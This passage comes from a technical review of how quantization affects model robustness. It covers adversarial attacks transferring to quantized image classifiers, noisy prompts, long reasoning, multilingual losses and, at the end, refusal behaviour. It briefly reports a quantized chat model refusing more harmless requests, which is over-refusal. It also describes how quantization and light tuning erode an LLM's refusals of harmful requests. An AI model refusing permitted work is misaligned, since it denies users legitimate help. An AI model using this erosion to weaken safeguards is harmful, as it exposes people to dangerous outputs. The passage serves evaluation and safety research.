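Many developers publish a full-precision model and run a quantized version on phones or cameras. An attacker can then alter pictures to fool the public model and try them on the device. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey of language models on local devices, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that such transferred attacks are often more successful against quantized models than against unquantized ones. They reason that the full-precision model's smooth gradients point in roughly the right direction for attacking the quantized one.

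Bernhard and colleagues found the reverse on image classifiers. Altered pictures transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized networks, and between quantized networks with different bit-widths. The networks' gradients were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities close to 0. Bernhard and colleagues also suggest that quantization can cancel an attack by rounding the original and altered activations to the same value. The Fraunhofer researchers had reported poor transfer in an earlier study.

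These findings may have little relevance to the phone in the example. Bernhard and colleagues appear to have trained each network separately, and networks trained that way can have quite different gradients even at the same precision. A model quantized after training keeps almost the same weights as its original, so attacks on the original should transfer to it much better.

The Gaussian formula for flips gives a rough estimate of how often an altered picture that fools the full-precision model also fools its quantized copy. If the full-precision model prefers the wrong class by m, the picture fools the copy unless rounding reverses that lead, so the probability of transfer is Φ(m/σ). In the earlier example with 512 inputs, σ was 0.66 for 4-bit weights and 0.036 for 8-bit weights. A lead of 0.25 transfers to the 4-bit copy 65% of the time and to the 8-bit copy practically always. Raising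 the lead to 1.0 increases the 4-bit figure to 93.5%. The calculation leaves out activation rounding, but it shows why an attacker who alters a picture slightly more than is needed to fool the full-precision model can expect to fool a quantized copy too.

The claim by Huang and colleagues that transferred attacks succeed more often on quantized models than on unquantized ones is therefore partly plausible. Transfer should work well against a model quantized after training, and it can beat a direct attack when gradients are masked. For binary networks, Gupta and Ajanthan found that images prepared on a full-precision network worked better than ordinary PGD on the binary one. But this does not establish the difference between quantized and unquantized models. Huang and colleagues support their claim with a single citation, to a 2024 paper on using quantized models to prepare attacks, and their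 own experiments concern accuracy, jailbreaks and privacy.

Bernhard and colleagues tried to use the poor transfer of attacks between networks as a defence by combining five networks, one in FP32 and four with 1 to 4 bits. The ensemble gave an answer only if at least four networks agreed on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN. It answered 87% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and got 90% of those right, but 56% of the pictures altered with BIM on the FP32 network still fooled it. Bernhard and colleagues say the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

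### Guarantees at one precision

Formal verification tries to prove that no input within the budget changes the answer, which a failed attack does not establish. Such a proof applies only to the exact function analysed. Quantization changes that function, so a proof for the original network does not cover the quantized one.

A tiny classifier with two inputs shows the problem. It gives the right answer when this score is positive:

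    score = 0.20 · x₁ − 0.15 · x₂

Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.05. The worst case is x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 1.05, where the score is 0.0325, so the full-precision classifier is provably robust to changes of this size. The table shows the effect of rounding its weights to a grid from −1 to 1.

| Weights | Rounded values | Worst-case score | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
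| Full precision | 0.20 and −0.15 | 0.033 | Yes |
| 5 bits | 3/15 and −2/15 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 4 bits | 1/7 and −1/7 | −0.014 | No |
| 3 bits | 1/3 and 0 | 0.317 | Yes |

The 4-bit grid rounds both weights to the same size, while the 3-bit grid happens to round them to different sizes. Robustness can therefore disappear when one bit is removed and return when another is removed, so proofs of robustness at 3 and 5 bits would not establish it at 4 bits.

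A proof about the original network also holds for the quantized one if the worst-case score is larger than the greatest possible rounding error. In the example with 512 inputs of 0.5, that error is 18.3 per score at 4 bits and 1.0 at 8 bits. One class's lead over another depends on two scores, so it would have to exceed 36.6 at 4 bits and 2.0 at 8 bits. Few predictions have such wide margins, so a developer usually has to verify the quantized network itself.

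Rounded activations make it hard to prove that no allowed input change causes an error. If the attacker can push each of 100 activations across one rounding threshold, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and a proof has to rule out an error in each one. Searching for errors with integer programming is also slow. Bernhard and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on binary networks that works on handwritten digits but takes too much computation for large networks. Gupta and Ajanthan compared it with their rescaled PGD on a small digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 units, and rescaled PGD changed more answers at every attack budget.

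## Language models: noisy prompts and the best use of limited memory

A fixed amount of memory can hold a small language model at high precision or a larger one at low precision. Experiments with several families of models favour the larger model with 4-bit weights. Users' prompts contain spelling mistakes, slang and stray characters that are not meant to mislead the model. Larger models handle this noise much better, which strengthens the case for them. There is far less evidence that rounding itself makes a model more robust.

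### Next-token probabilities and entropy

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software either picks the likeliest token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

    H = −Σ_v p(v) · ln p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v, and the entropy is 0 if one token has a probability of 1. Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at 0.90, "Lyon" at 0.06 and "the" at 0.04, which gives an entropy of 0.39. If a typing error in the prompt changed these to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the entropy would be 1.03. The most likely answer would still be "Paris", but a program could treat the higher entropy as a warning.

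A typing error changes the tokens the model receives. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually keeps a common word such as "France" whole but may split "Frnace" into several fragments. The model has to recover the word from these fragments and the rest of the sentence. If it only partly succeeds, its margin shrinks and rounding changes more answers, as in the earlier example with fog.

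### How much typing errors matter before quantization

For *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight well-known tests without changing the right answers. Some alterations changed single words by adding typos or extra spaces, or by splitting or merging words. Others put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt (padding) or paraphrased the question. In a check of sampled questions, 99.8% of the altered versions kept all the information needed to answer.

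The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six models lost under the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
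| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

These are worst cases, and a typical alteration does less harm. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2%. Some pairs of alterations did much more harm, lowering Qwen3-8B's score on the same test by about 45%. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering helped little, cutting its average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points under the three most harmful word-level changes.

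A single alteration also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many differences between a quantized model and its original are only a point or two, so a study that uses one prompt format could easily find a difference that disappears or changes sign with another format.

### Comparing models that take up the same memory

The size of a model's weights in memory depends on two numbers:

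    total model bits = number of parameters × bits per parameter

Sixteen gigabytes of memory can hold 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 16 billion at 8 bits, or 32 billion at 4 bits. Comparing models that use the same total number of bits therefore shows whether the benefit of more parameters outweighs the harm from rounding.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, made this comparison in more than 35,000 experiments on models from five families, with between 19 million and 176 billion parameters. They stored the weights in 3 to 16 bits, kept the activations at 16 bits and averaged accuracy over four tests of language understanding and common sense.

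For a fixed total number of bits, accuracy rose steadily as precision dropped from 16 bits per weight to 4, then fell at 3. The one exception was BLOOM-176B, which did slightly but not significantly better at 3 bits. The largest OPT and Pythia models fell to about 35% accuracy at 3 bits, close to chance. Above 3 bits, the curves of accuracy against total bits were nearly parallel, so a given bit-width reduced accuracy by about the same amount at every model size.

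Models come in only a few sizes, so 4 bits may not be the best choice for a particular machine. On a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, a model with 66 billion parameters fits at 5 bits (41 gigabytes), but one with 175 billion doesn't fit even at 4 bits (88 gigabytes). Dettmers and Zettlemoyer recommend the 5-bit model in that case.

Sharing each scale among 64 weights instead of 1,024 used about a quarter of a bit more per weight and improved 4-bit accuracy almost as much as adding a whole bit.

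Their main experiments used simple quantization without calibration data. The best bit-width depends partly on the quantization method, because better methods can make lower bit-widths more useful. In a small comparison with one scale for every 64 weights, 2-bit GPTQ had a lower perplexity (9.18) than their own 3-bit floating-point format (9.99).

### Memory and speed on a real machine

In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) measured the memory use and speed of several Qwen3 models answering one prompt at a time on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

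| Model | Weights (GB) | Memory in use (GB) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16 bits | 8.2 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 266 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 bits | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 463 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 bits | 15.3 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 bits | 7.6 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 201 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 bits | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 339 |
| Qwen3-32B, 4 bits | 15.3 | 15.5 | 8.7 | 150 |

The 4-bit Qwen3-32B used the same memory as the 16-bit Qwen3-8B and was slightly faster, although it has about four times as many parameters. When a processor handles one prompt at a time, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so speed depends mainly on the total number of bits in the weights. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer point out that speed depends less on this total when a server answers many users at once.

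Models that use the same amount of memory can still differ in speed. At about 4 gigabytes, the 8-bit Qwen3-4B took a third less time per token than the 4-bit Qwen3-8B. In the last two columns, the reported tokens per second are 9% to 31% higher than the time per token implies, so the table is better for broad comparisons than for small differences. Memory in use was only about 0.2 gigabytes above the size of the weights, but long conversations would need more for the key-value cache.

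### Accuracy on noisy prompts

In their main experiment, Ayadi and colleagues tested how these trade-offs change when prompts contain errors. They quantized four LLaMA models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, to 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. The main comparison covered GPTQ, AWQ, bitsandbytes, HQQ, Quanto and AQLM. With the originals and a few additional versions, they had 63 models.

The models answered quiz questions (TriviaQA), conversational questions about a passage (CoQA) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). Each test used 1,000 prompts and limited answers to 20 tokens.

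Nine of the 15 alterations changed characters, for example by swapping two letters, replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or inserting an emoji. The other six changed words, for example by repeating one, adding "lol" or translating one into another language. Each altered prompt had either 4 or 16 changes. There were 5,859 runs, including those with unaltered prompts.

The table shows results for the original 16-bit models on TriviaQA, and the results for altered prompts are averages over all 15 kinds of change. The AUROC measures how well high entropy identifies wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance.

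| Model | Accuracy (%), no changes | 4 changes | 16 changes | AUROC, no changes | 4 changes | 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 33.8 | 19.2 | 7.8 | 0.683 | 0.636 | 0.578 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 54.9 | 38.4 | 18.9 | 0.722 | 0.689 | 0.608 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.1 | 51.9 | 28.3 | 0.715 | 0.691 | 0.640 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 72.8 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 0.503 | 0.557 | 0.595 |

Larger models lost a much smaller share of their accuracy. With 4 changes per prompt, the relative drop was 43% for the 1B model, 25% for the 8B model and 3% for the 70B model. With 16 changes, it was 77%, 59% and 31%. Some questions were probably unanswerable after 16 changes, because a typical quiz question has fewer than 16 words and word-level changes could alter every word.

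Ayadi and colleagues compared LLaMA-3-8B with five of its 4-bit versions and found that their accuracy on altered prompts stayed close to the original's. For a fixed number of total bits, 4-bit models were the most accurate on both clean and altered prompts, while 2-bit models were much less accurate. Most 3-bit models also did worse, but the 70B model quantized to 3 bits with HQQ was about as accurate as the 4-bit version.

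The main reason to choose 4 bits for noisy prompts is therefore that a larger model fits in memory. The 4-bit 8B model takes up about 4 gigabytes, and the 16-bit 3B model about 6. At 16 bits, the 8B model was 13.5 points more accurate than the 3B model on prompts with 4 changes each. Quantizing the 8B model to 4 bits would have to lower its accuracy by about that much to cancel the advantage.

Extra parameters also help more when prompts are noisy. Going from 8 to 4 bits makes room for twice as many parameters in the same memory. Between the 8B and 70B models, each doubling of the parameter count added about 1.2 points of accuracy on clean quiz questions but about 6 points with 4 changes per prompt. A rounding loss of about 1.2 points could therefore cancel the gain from a doubling on clean questions, but on noisy ones the loss would have to be about 6 points.

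Ayadi and colleagues found the same advantage for 4 bits in OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion. Medium-sized and large Qwen3 models also did well at 3 bits, another sign that the best bit-width varies by model.

### Why accuracy drops below 4 bits

To explain the advantage of 4 bits, Ayadi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each quantized model's next-token probabilities and the original's. The divergence was large at 2 bits. At 3 bits it was clearly higher than at 4, but it shrank as the models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is consistent with larger 3-bit models performing better. At 4 bits it was small for every model size.

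The KL divergence was even smaller at 8 bits, but a 4-bit model can have twice as many parameters in the same memory. Ayadi and colleagues conclude that extra parameters help more than extra precision down to about 4 bits, but below that rounding does too much damage.

This explains why 4-bit models are more accurate for their size, but it cannot explain why a quantized model would be more reliable than the original. KL divergence measures how much a model's output has changed, not whether it got better or worse.

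Pruning was a worse way to save memory than quantization. Ayadi and colleagues removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights from the LLaMA models, and accuracy and reliability fell as they removed more. Removing a small share kept accuracy close to the original's, but removing 10% of the weights saves at most 10% of the memory, compared with 75% for 4-bit weights. They also tried removing two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that some processors can use to save time. This also did noticeable damage, though less in the larger models.

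### Does quantization make models more robust?

Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization makes models more robust to natural changes in prompts, and that reliability peaks in moderate-sized models at 4 bits. Since 4-bit accuracy on altered prompts was only close to the original model's, the robustness claim depends largely on how well entropy identifies wrong answers. Quantizing LLaMA-3-8B with GPTQ, AWQ or HQQ improved this identification on altered prompts.

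LLaMA-3-70B's results show why this is a poor measure of robustness. On clean prompts its AUROC was 0.503, so its entropy was no better than chance at finding errors. With 16 changes per prompt, its AUROC rose to 0.595, which would make the model more reliable by this measure, even though its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 50.3%.

AUROC can also rise because a model makes more low-confidence errors. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and has an AUROC of 0.60. Quantization then turns 50 right answers into wrong ones, all with higher entropy than any of the remaining right answers. If the original 300 wrong answers still have an AUROC of 0.60 against the remaining right ones, the overall AUROC rises to (300 × 0.60 + 50 × 1) / 350, or about 0.66, while accuracy falls by 5 points.

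A more useful measure is the accuracy of the answers that remain after a user discards the most uncertain ones. If the entropies of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC and accuracy figures for TriviaQA are enough for a rough estimate. After a user discards the 20% of answers with the highest entropy, about 75.5% of the 8B model's remaining answers would be right on clean prompts, compared with about 73% of the 70B model's. With 4 changes per prompt, the figures would be about 58% and 72%. The 8B model's more informative entropy gives it a small advantage on clean prompts, but the 70B model is far better on noisy ones despite its lower AUROC.

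The 70B model's poor AUROC may partly reflect how the test works. Ayadi and colleagues averaged entropy over all generated tokens. If a model answers in two tokens and then writes 18 more, the average mostly reflects the later text. The scoring may also have marked some right answers wrong because of their wording, and entropy could not identify those as errors. Either problem would affect the comparison between small and large models.

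The evidence for a peak at moderate size is also thin. Ayadi and colleagues fitted a curve with three coefficients to the results at each bit-width, using at most four sizes of LLaMA model and none between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The location of the peak therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and the decline after it depends heavily on one unusual model. The OPT and Qwen3 results showed similar patterns, which makes a peak more plausible but doesn't establish where it is.

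Their main charts also show only the best version at each bit-width. LLaMA-3-8B had seven 4-bit versions but only one 16-bit original. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.016. If the seven versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 0.02 above their average by chance. The actual advantage from chance is probably smaller because all seven answered the same questions.

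Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a separate comparison of single methods, 4-bit models often matched or beat the originals on entropy and Brier score. Rounding may help by making overconfident models less confident. When a model's logit for one of two tokens is 3 higher than for the other, the first token has a probability of 95.3%. If rounding raises the gap to 4 half the time and lowers it to 2 the other half, the average probability falls to 93.1%. This improves the Brier score if the model was too confident, but a developer could get a similar effect by rescaling the original model's logits.

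Two of the study's four authors, Stephan Günnemann and Bertrand Charpentier, list an affiliation with Pruna AI, a model compression company that has an interest in showing that quantization is beneficial. However, the figures that cast the most doubt on the claim come from the study's own appendix.

The best quantization method by entropy can also differ from the best by accuracy. At 4 bits on clean quiz questions, GPTQ had the best AUROC for the three smaller models, while AWQ or HQQ had the best accuracy.

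### A larger quantized model or a smaller trained one

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of filling about 14 gigabytes of memory, with a 16-bit model of 7 billion parameters or with a 13-billion-parameter model compressed to half its size. They used two Llama 2 models and Vicuna, all older than the LLaMA-3 models that Ayadi and colleagues tested. They tested knowledge with MMLU and scored eight aspects of trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Three of these were robustness to sentences altered to cause errors, to inputs unlike the training data, and to misleading examples in the prompt.

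No score fell by 3 points or more when the 13B models were quantized to 8 bits. Before quantization, the 7B chat version of Llama 2 beat the 13B version by more than 5 points on altered sentences and on unfamiliar inputs, while the 13B version did better on knowledge and misleading examples. The 8-bit 13B model kept these strengths and weaknesses, so for the same memory the 7B model did better on two of the three robustness tests.

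Given this result, the advice to choose the largest model that fits does not always hold, at least for chat models of that generation. Refusals may explain part of the gap, because they counted as errors on the altered sentences and the two models may have refused at different rates. Ayadi and colleagues avoided this problem by using mostly base models, which are not trained to refuse.

At 4 bits, the 13B Llama 2 chat model lost no more than 5 points on any measure. Its score for recognising immoral actions rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and 62.8 with AWQ, but the gain vanished at 3 bits. Hong and colleagues note that such gains often appeared where the original model did badly. LLaMA-3-70B's entropy score on clean prompts is similar, since a score at chance level can hardly get worse.

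The 3-bit models show that a knowledge test can miss a loss of robustness. With GPTQ, the 13B chat model lost about 8 points on MMLU but about 30 on unfamiliar inputs. Part of that loss occurred because the model did not follow instructions. When asked to answer "positive" or "negative", it wrote fragments such as "neg" or nothing. A more lenient scoring program could have accepted some of these answers, but other software that expects the exact word would also reject them. With AWQ, the 3-bit model lost about 3 points on MMLU and did not collapse on unfamiliar inputs.

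The choice of calibration text also added uncertainty. Hong and colleagues repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit quantization with three random samples of it. With GPTQ at 4 bits, the scores for misleading examples, fairness and ethics varied by more than 5 points, and at 3 bits some scores varied by as much as 15. This variation did not show up in the MMLU scores. A developer who quantizes below 8 bits therefore needs to test the exact copy that will be used, because another copy made with the same method may behave differently.

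### Writing code from altered prompts

Programming is a stricter test because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested code generation with models from four families, ranging from 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They capitalized letters in the prompt, replaced words with synonyms, or translated the prompt into German and back, and compared each model with a copy quantized with bitsandbytes.

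In one example, a prompt asked DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to count the lists in "a given number of lists", which translation changed to "a specified number of lists". Given the altered prompt, the original model wrote a program that returned the length of the whole input, while the quantized copy still counted only the items that were lists. Both programs return the right answer, 4, on the prompt's own example, because every item in it is a list, and they differ only on inputs that mix lists with other items.

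Fang and colleagues report that the quantized model was more robust in 51.59% of comparisons and the original in 42.86%, and conclude that quantization often improves robustness. They used a score that divides the original's loss by the quantized model's:

    score = (clean_orig − altered_orig) / (clean_quant − altered_quant)

Each term is the share of programs that pass their tests, and a score above 1 means that the quantized model lost less. The score compares losses in percentage points, so it favours a model that started out worse. If the original falls from 50% to 40% and the quantized copy from 45% to 36%, the score is 1.11, although both models lost a fifth of their accuracy. The score is also unreliable when a model does better on the altered prompts. If the original falls from 50% to 48% and the copy rises from 45% to 46%, the score is −2, which would wrongly count as a win for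 the original.

The difference between 51.59% and 42.86% could also be chance. The percentages match 65 wins for the quantized models, 54 for the originals and 7 ties in 126 comparisons. If those are the counts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time if neither side had an advantage. The comparisons also reuse the same models and programming problems, so they provide less evidence than 126 independent tests would. The results are consistent with quantized models being about as robust as their originals when writing code, which an earlier study by Wei and others also found.

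## Language-model failures that average scores hide

A quantized language model can match the original's average score but do much worse on one kind of task, just as an image classifier can fail on a whole category with little change in average accuracy. Newly correct answers can also offset newly wrong ones in the average. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions about which of two answers was better, but its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points.

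### Long answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. One changed token can therefore alter everything after it. Suppose every token has the same small probability p that rounding changes it in a way that ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens then escapes with probability

    P(escape) = (1 − p)^n

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of an error, the chance of an error-free output is 99.9% for a one-token answer to a multiple-choice question, 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of this risk.

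Real models can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Many token changes are harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and a model can correct a mistake a few lines later. But it can also abandon a correct result, and rounding can make its answers longer, which gives errors more chances to occur.

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The last column counts the problems where the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but did not give it as the final answer.

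| Version | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens of reasoning | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.6 | 5,200 | 19 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 71.6 | 6,800 | 39 |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4 | 8,000 | 64 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 47.0 | 23,400 | 139 |

Quantizing only the weights to 4 bits largely preserved both accuracy and length. Problems appeared at 3 bits when only the weights were quantized, and at 4 bits when the activations and key-value cache also had low precision.

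These figures allow a rough estimate of p. The 3-bit GPTQ model kept 84% of the original's accuracy over 6,800 tokens, or one fatal change in about 38,000 tokens. The same calculation gives one in about 39,000 for AWQ and 31,000 for FlatQuant, so these models are far more reliable per token than the 0.1% example. AWQ and GPTQ have almost the same rate, which suggests that longer reasoning could account for most of the difference in accuracy between them. But failure may also cause some of the extra length, since a model that has gone wrong may keep generating text.

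Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by cause, after checking its labels against human ones. Cases where the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it made up 26% of the original model's errors and 52% of the 3-bit AWQ model's. Other errors also rose, from 53 to 126, so abandoned answers explain only part of the increase.

The quantized model's next-token probabilities differed most from the original's at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. The differences were largest where the original was uncertain, which fits the earlier finding that rounding mostly changes answers with small margins. Lowering the scores of 50 such words reduced how often the 3-bit AWQ model abandoned a right answer by up to 58%, while lowering the scores of random tokens did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the extra hesitation causes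 errors.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compared six reasoning tests (mathematics, programming, science and multi-step puzzles) with three general tests of knowledge and common sense. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points (negative values are gains), and the average increase in reasoning length.

| Model and method | Loss on reasoning tests | Loss on general tests | Extra reasoning tokens |
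|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit nearest rounding | 11.3 | −1.7 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit AWQ | −0.7 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit GPTQ | 5.4 | 2.7 | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit AWQ | 26.8 | 3.3 | 276% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit AWQ | 0.7 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3-bit AWQ | 6.4 | 4.3 | 33% |

Each test had only 100 questions, except one that had 30, so differences of a point or two mean little. The 276% increase depends heavily on one programming test, where reasoning became more than ten times as long. Without that test, the average increase is still 140%.

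Longer answers can also cancel the time quantization saves. A 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds on one set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 285 for the BF16 model, although models normally generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times faster with 4-bit weights.

These losses are smaller in larger models. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), going from 8 to 4 bits lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 73.08% to 72.67% and that of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 21.31% to 12.77%. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning withstood quantization better than those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers.

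### Long inputs and the key-value cache

Rounding errors in the key-value cache persist because the model uses the stored activations of all earlier tokens at every step. A 128,000-token document also gives the model 32 times as much text to search as a 4,000-token one, so a rounding error that was harmless in the short document may lead it to the wrong passage in the long one.

With some 2-bit cache methods, accuracy drops sharply as the text gets longer. Using the method from *WUSH-KV*, Qwen3-8B found facts hidden in 4,000 tokens of text 97.4% of the time. Its accuracy was close to the BF16 model's up to 8,000 tokens but fell to 57.3% at 128,000.

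This decline is avoidable. *D-Quant* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 86.5 on RULER, a set of long-document tasks, with 2.26 bits per cached value, compared with 87.3 in BF16. The quantized model's scores stayed close to the BF16 scores at every length up to 128,000 tokens, while those of older low-bit methods in the same comparison fell rapidly as the text grew. These results come from the paper that proposes the method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

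Quantizing the cache also lowers accuracy on long answers. *Kitty* (2025) tested models on AIME, a mathematics competition, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. With KIVI, an established method for 2-bit caches, accuracy fell by about 13 points on average. Keeping the first 32 tokens at full precision cut the loss to 6–8 points. The paper's own method, which keeps an eighth of the channels at 4 bits, lost 3–4 points.

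The average over several long-document tasks can also hide large changes on individual tasks. In *KVLinC* (2025), KIVI with about 2.5 bits per value lowered the average score of Llama-3.2-3B over 14 tasks from 40.4 to 39.4. The score fell from 33.5 to 26.4 on summaries of government reports and rose from 28.0 to 32.5 on one question-answering task.

### Languages with less training text

A model probably has smaller margins in languages that are rare in its training data, so rounding would change more of its answers in them. Calibrating on English text may add to the damage with GPTQ, which Chimoto and colleagues found to be sensitive to the calibration language.

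Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, tested four multilingual models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. With 8-bit weights, scores hardly changed in any language. With 4-bit weights, scores fell more for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for European languages written in the Latin alphabet. For the 35-billion-parameter Command R, 4-bit GPTQ lowered scores on knowledge, translation and staying in the requested language by an average of 1.5% for those four languages and 0.4% for the European ones.

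The gap between English and other languages was much larger in mathematics. On school problems, the same 4-bit model lost 2.2% of its accuracy in English and an average of 13.1% in five other languages, where accuracy fell from 49.8% to 43.3%. The loss in Chinese was 17.3%. On the knowledge test, the model lost 1.8% in English and 2.0% in the other languages, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

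Cohere has not published how much text in each language its models were trained on, so Marchisio and colleagues instead used the amount of text per language in mC4, a public collection of web pages. For the 103-billion-parameter model, these amounts explained 24% of the variation in losses between languages with 8-bit weights and 63% with a simple 4-bit format. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just nine languages.

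Marchisio and colleagues also asked native-level speakers to compare the 103-billion-parameter model with its 4-bit copy on 150 demanding prompts per language. They report a 16.0% drop for Japanese, against 1.7% on automatic tests, and conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage. However, the two percentages measure different things, because the 16.0% is a drop in the 4-bit model's win rate from the expected 50% to 42%. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 points, so this drop is only about two standard errors. The human ratings also showed no clear effect of writing system, since French did worst, at 16.6%, and Korean lost only 4.6%.

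The evidence on low-resource languages is firmer for translation. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that Japanese and French stayed close to their full-precision scores, while Zulu and several languages of India started with lower scores and lost the most. Using 2-bit weights sharply reduced quality in every language pair. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, lost up to 5 points on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality.

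*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) examined k-quantization, a family of methods for models that run on personal computers. These methods can use an example text to decide which weights need more bits. The paper concludes, however, that using an English text does not disproportionately harm performance in other languages. Whether quantization harms some languages more than others therefore probably depends on the format.

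Rarity is also hard to separate from difficulty, because a low starting score in a language usually comes with small margins and inflates the relative drop. The same problem arises in specialist subjects, where hard questions are often also rare.

### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, so changing one early token can turn a refusal into an answer, or an answer into a refusal. Ordinary tests contain few harmful requests and do not detect either switch.

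Older models seemed to lose much of their safety training after quantization. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, applied four quantization methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. The unquantized Llama model complied with 0.3% of harmful instructions. After 4-bit quantization with AQLM, which tuned the model on ten examples, it complied with 18.5% when the examples were harmless and 77.4% when they contained harmful answers.

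Tuning on harmless examples is probably a bigger cause of the AQLM results than rounding. After this tuning, the 8-bit version complied with 17.1% of the instructions, almost as many as the 4-bit version, although its rounding errors were far smaller. Further training can weaken refusals even at full precision.

AWQ involves no such tuning, but its result needs a different baseline because Chen and colleagues tested it with unusual sampling settings that make compliance more likely. Under these settings, Llama complied with 29.8% of the instructions before quantization and 42.4% after 4-bit quantization. This 12.6-point increase is much smaller than the difference between 42.4% and the 0.3% baseline.

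The format seems to matter more than the number of bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while a measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. Seven of these nine used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. When a language model judged the refusals, Q4_K_M, a 4-bit llama.cpp format that stores some weights more precisely, never changed them by more than 2.7 points, while the largest AWQ loss was 57 points. The measure of refusal therefore affects the result too.

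Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 400 prompts that disguise a harmful request. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more reluctant in general, not better at recognising harm. In a separate stress test that made refusal harder, Qwen2.5-3B instead gave more harmful replies, with the rate rising from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

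Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual random versions moved the results by several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. The shift in refusals therefore came from the particular errors in each 4-bit copy, and their size alone could not predict it. Q4_K_M changed neither model significantly.

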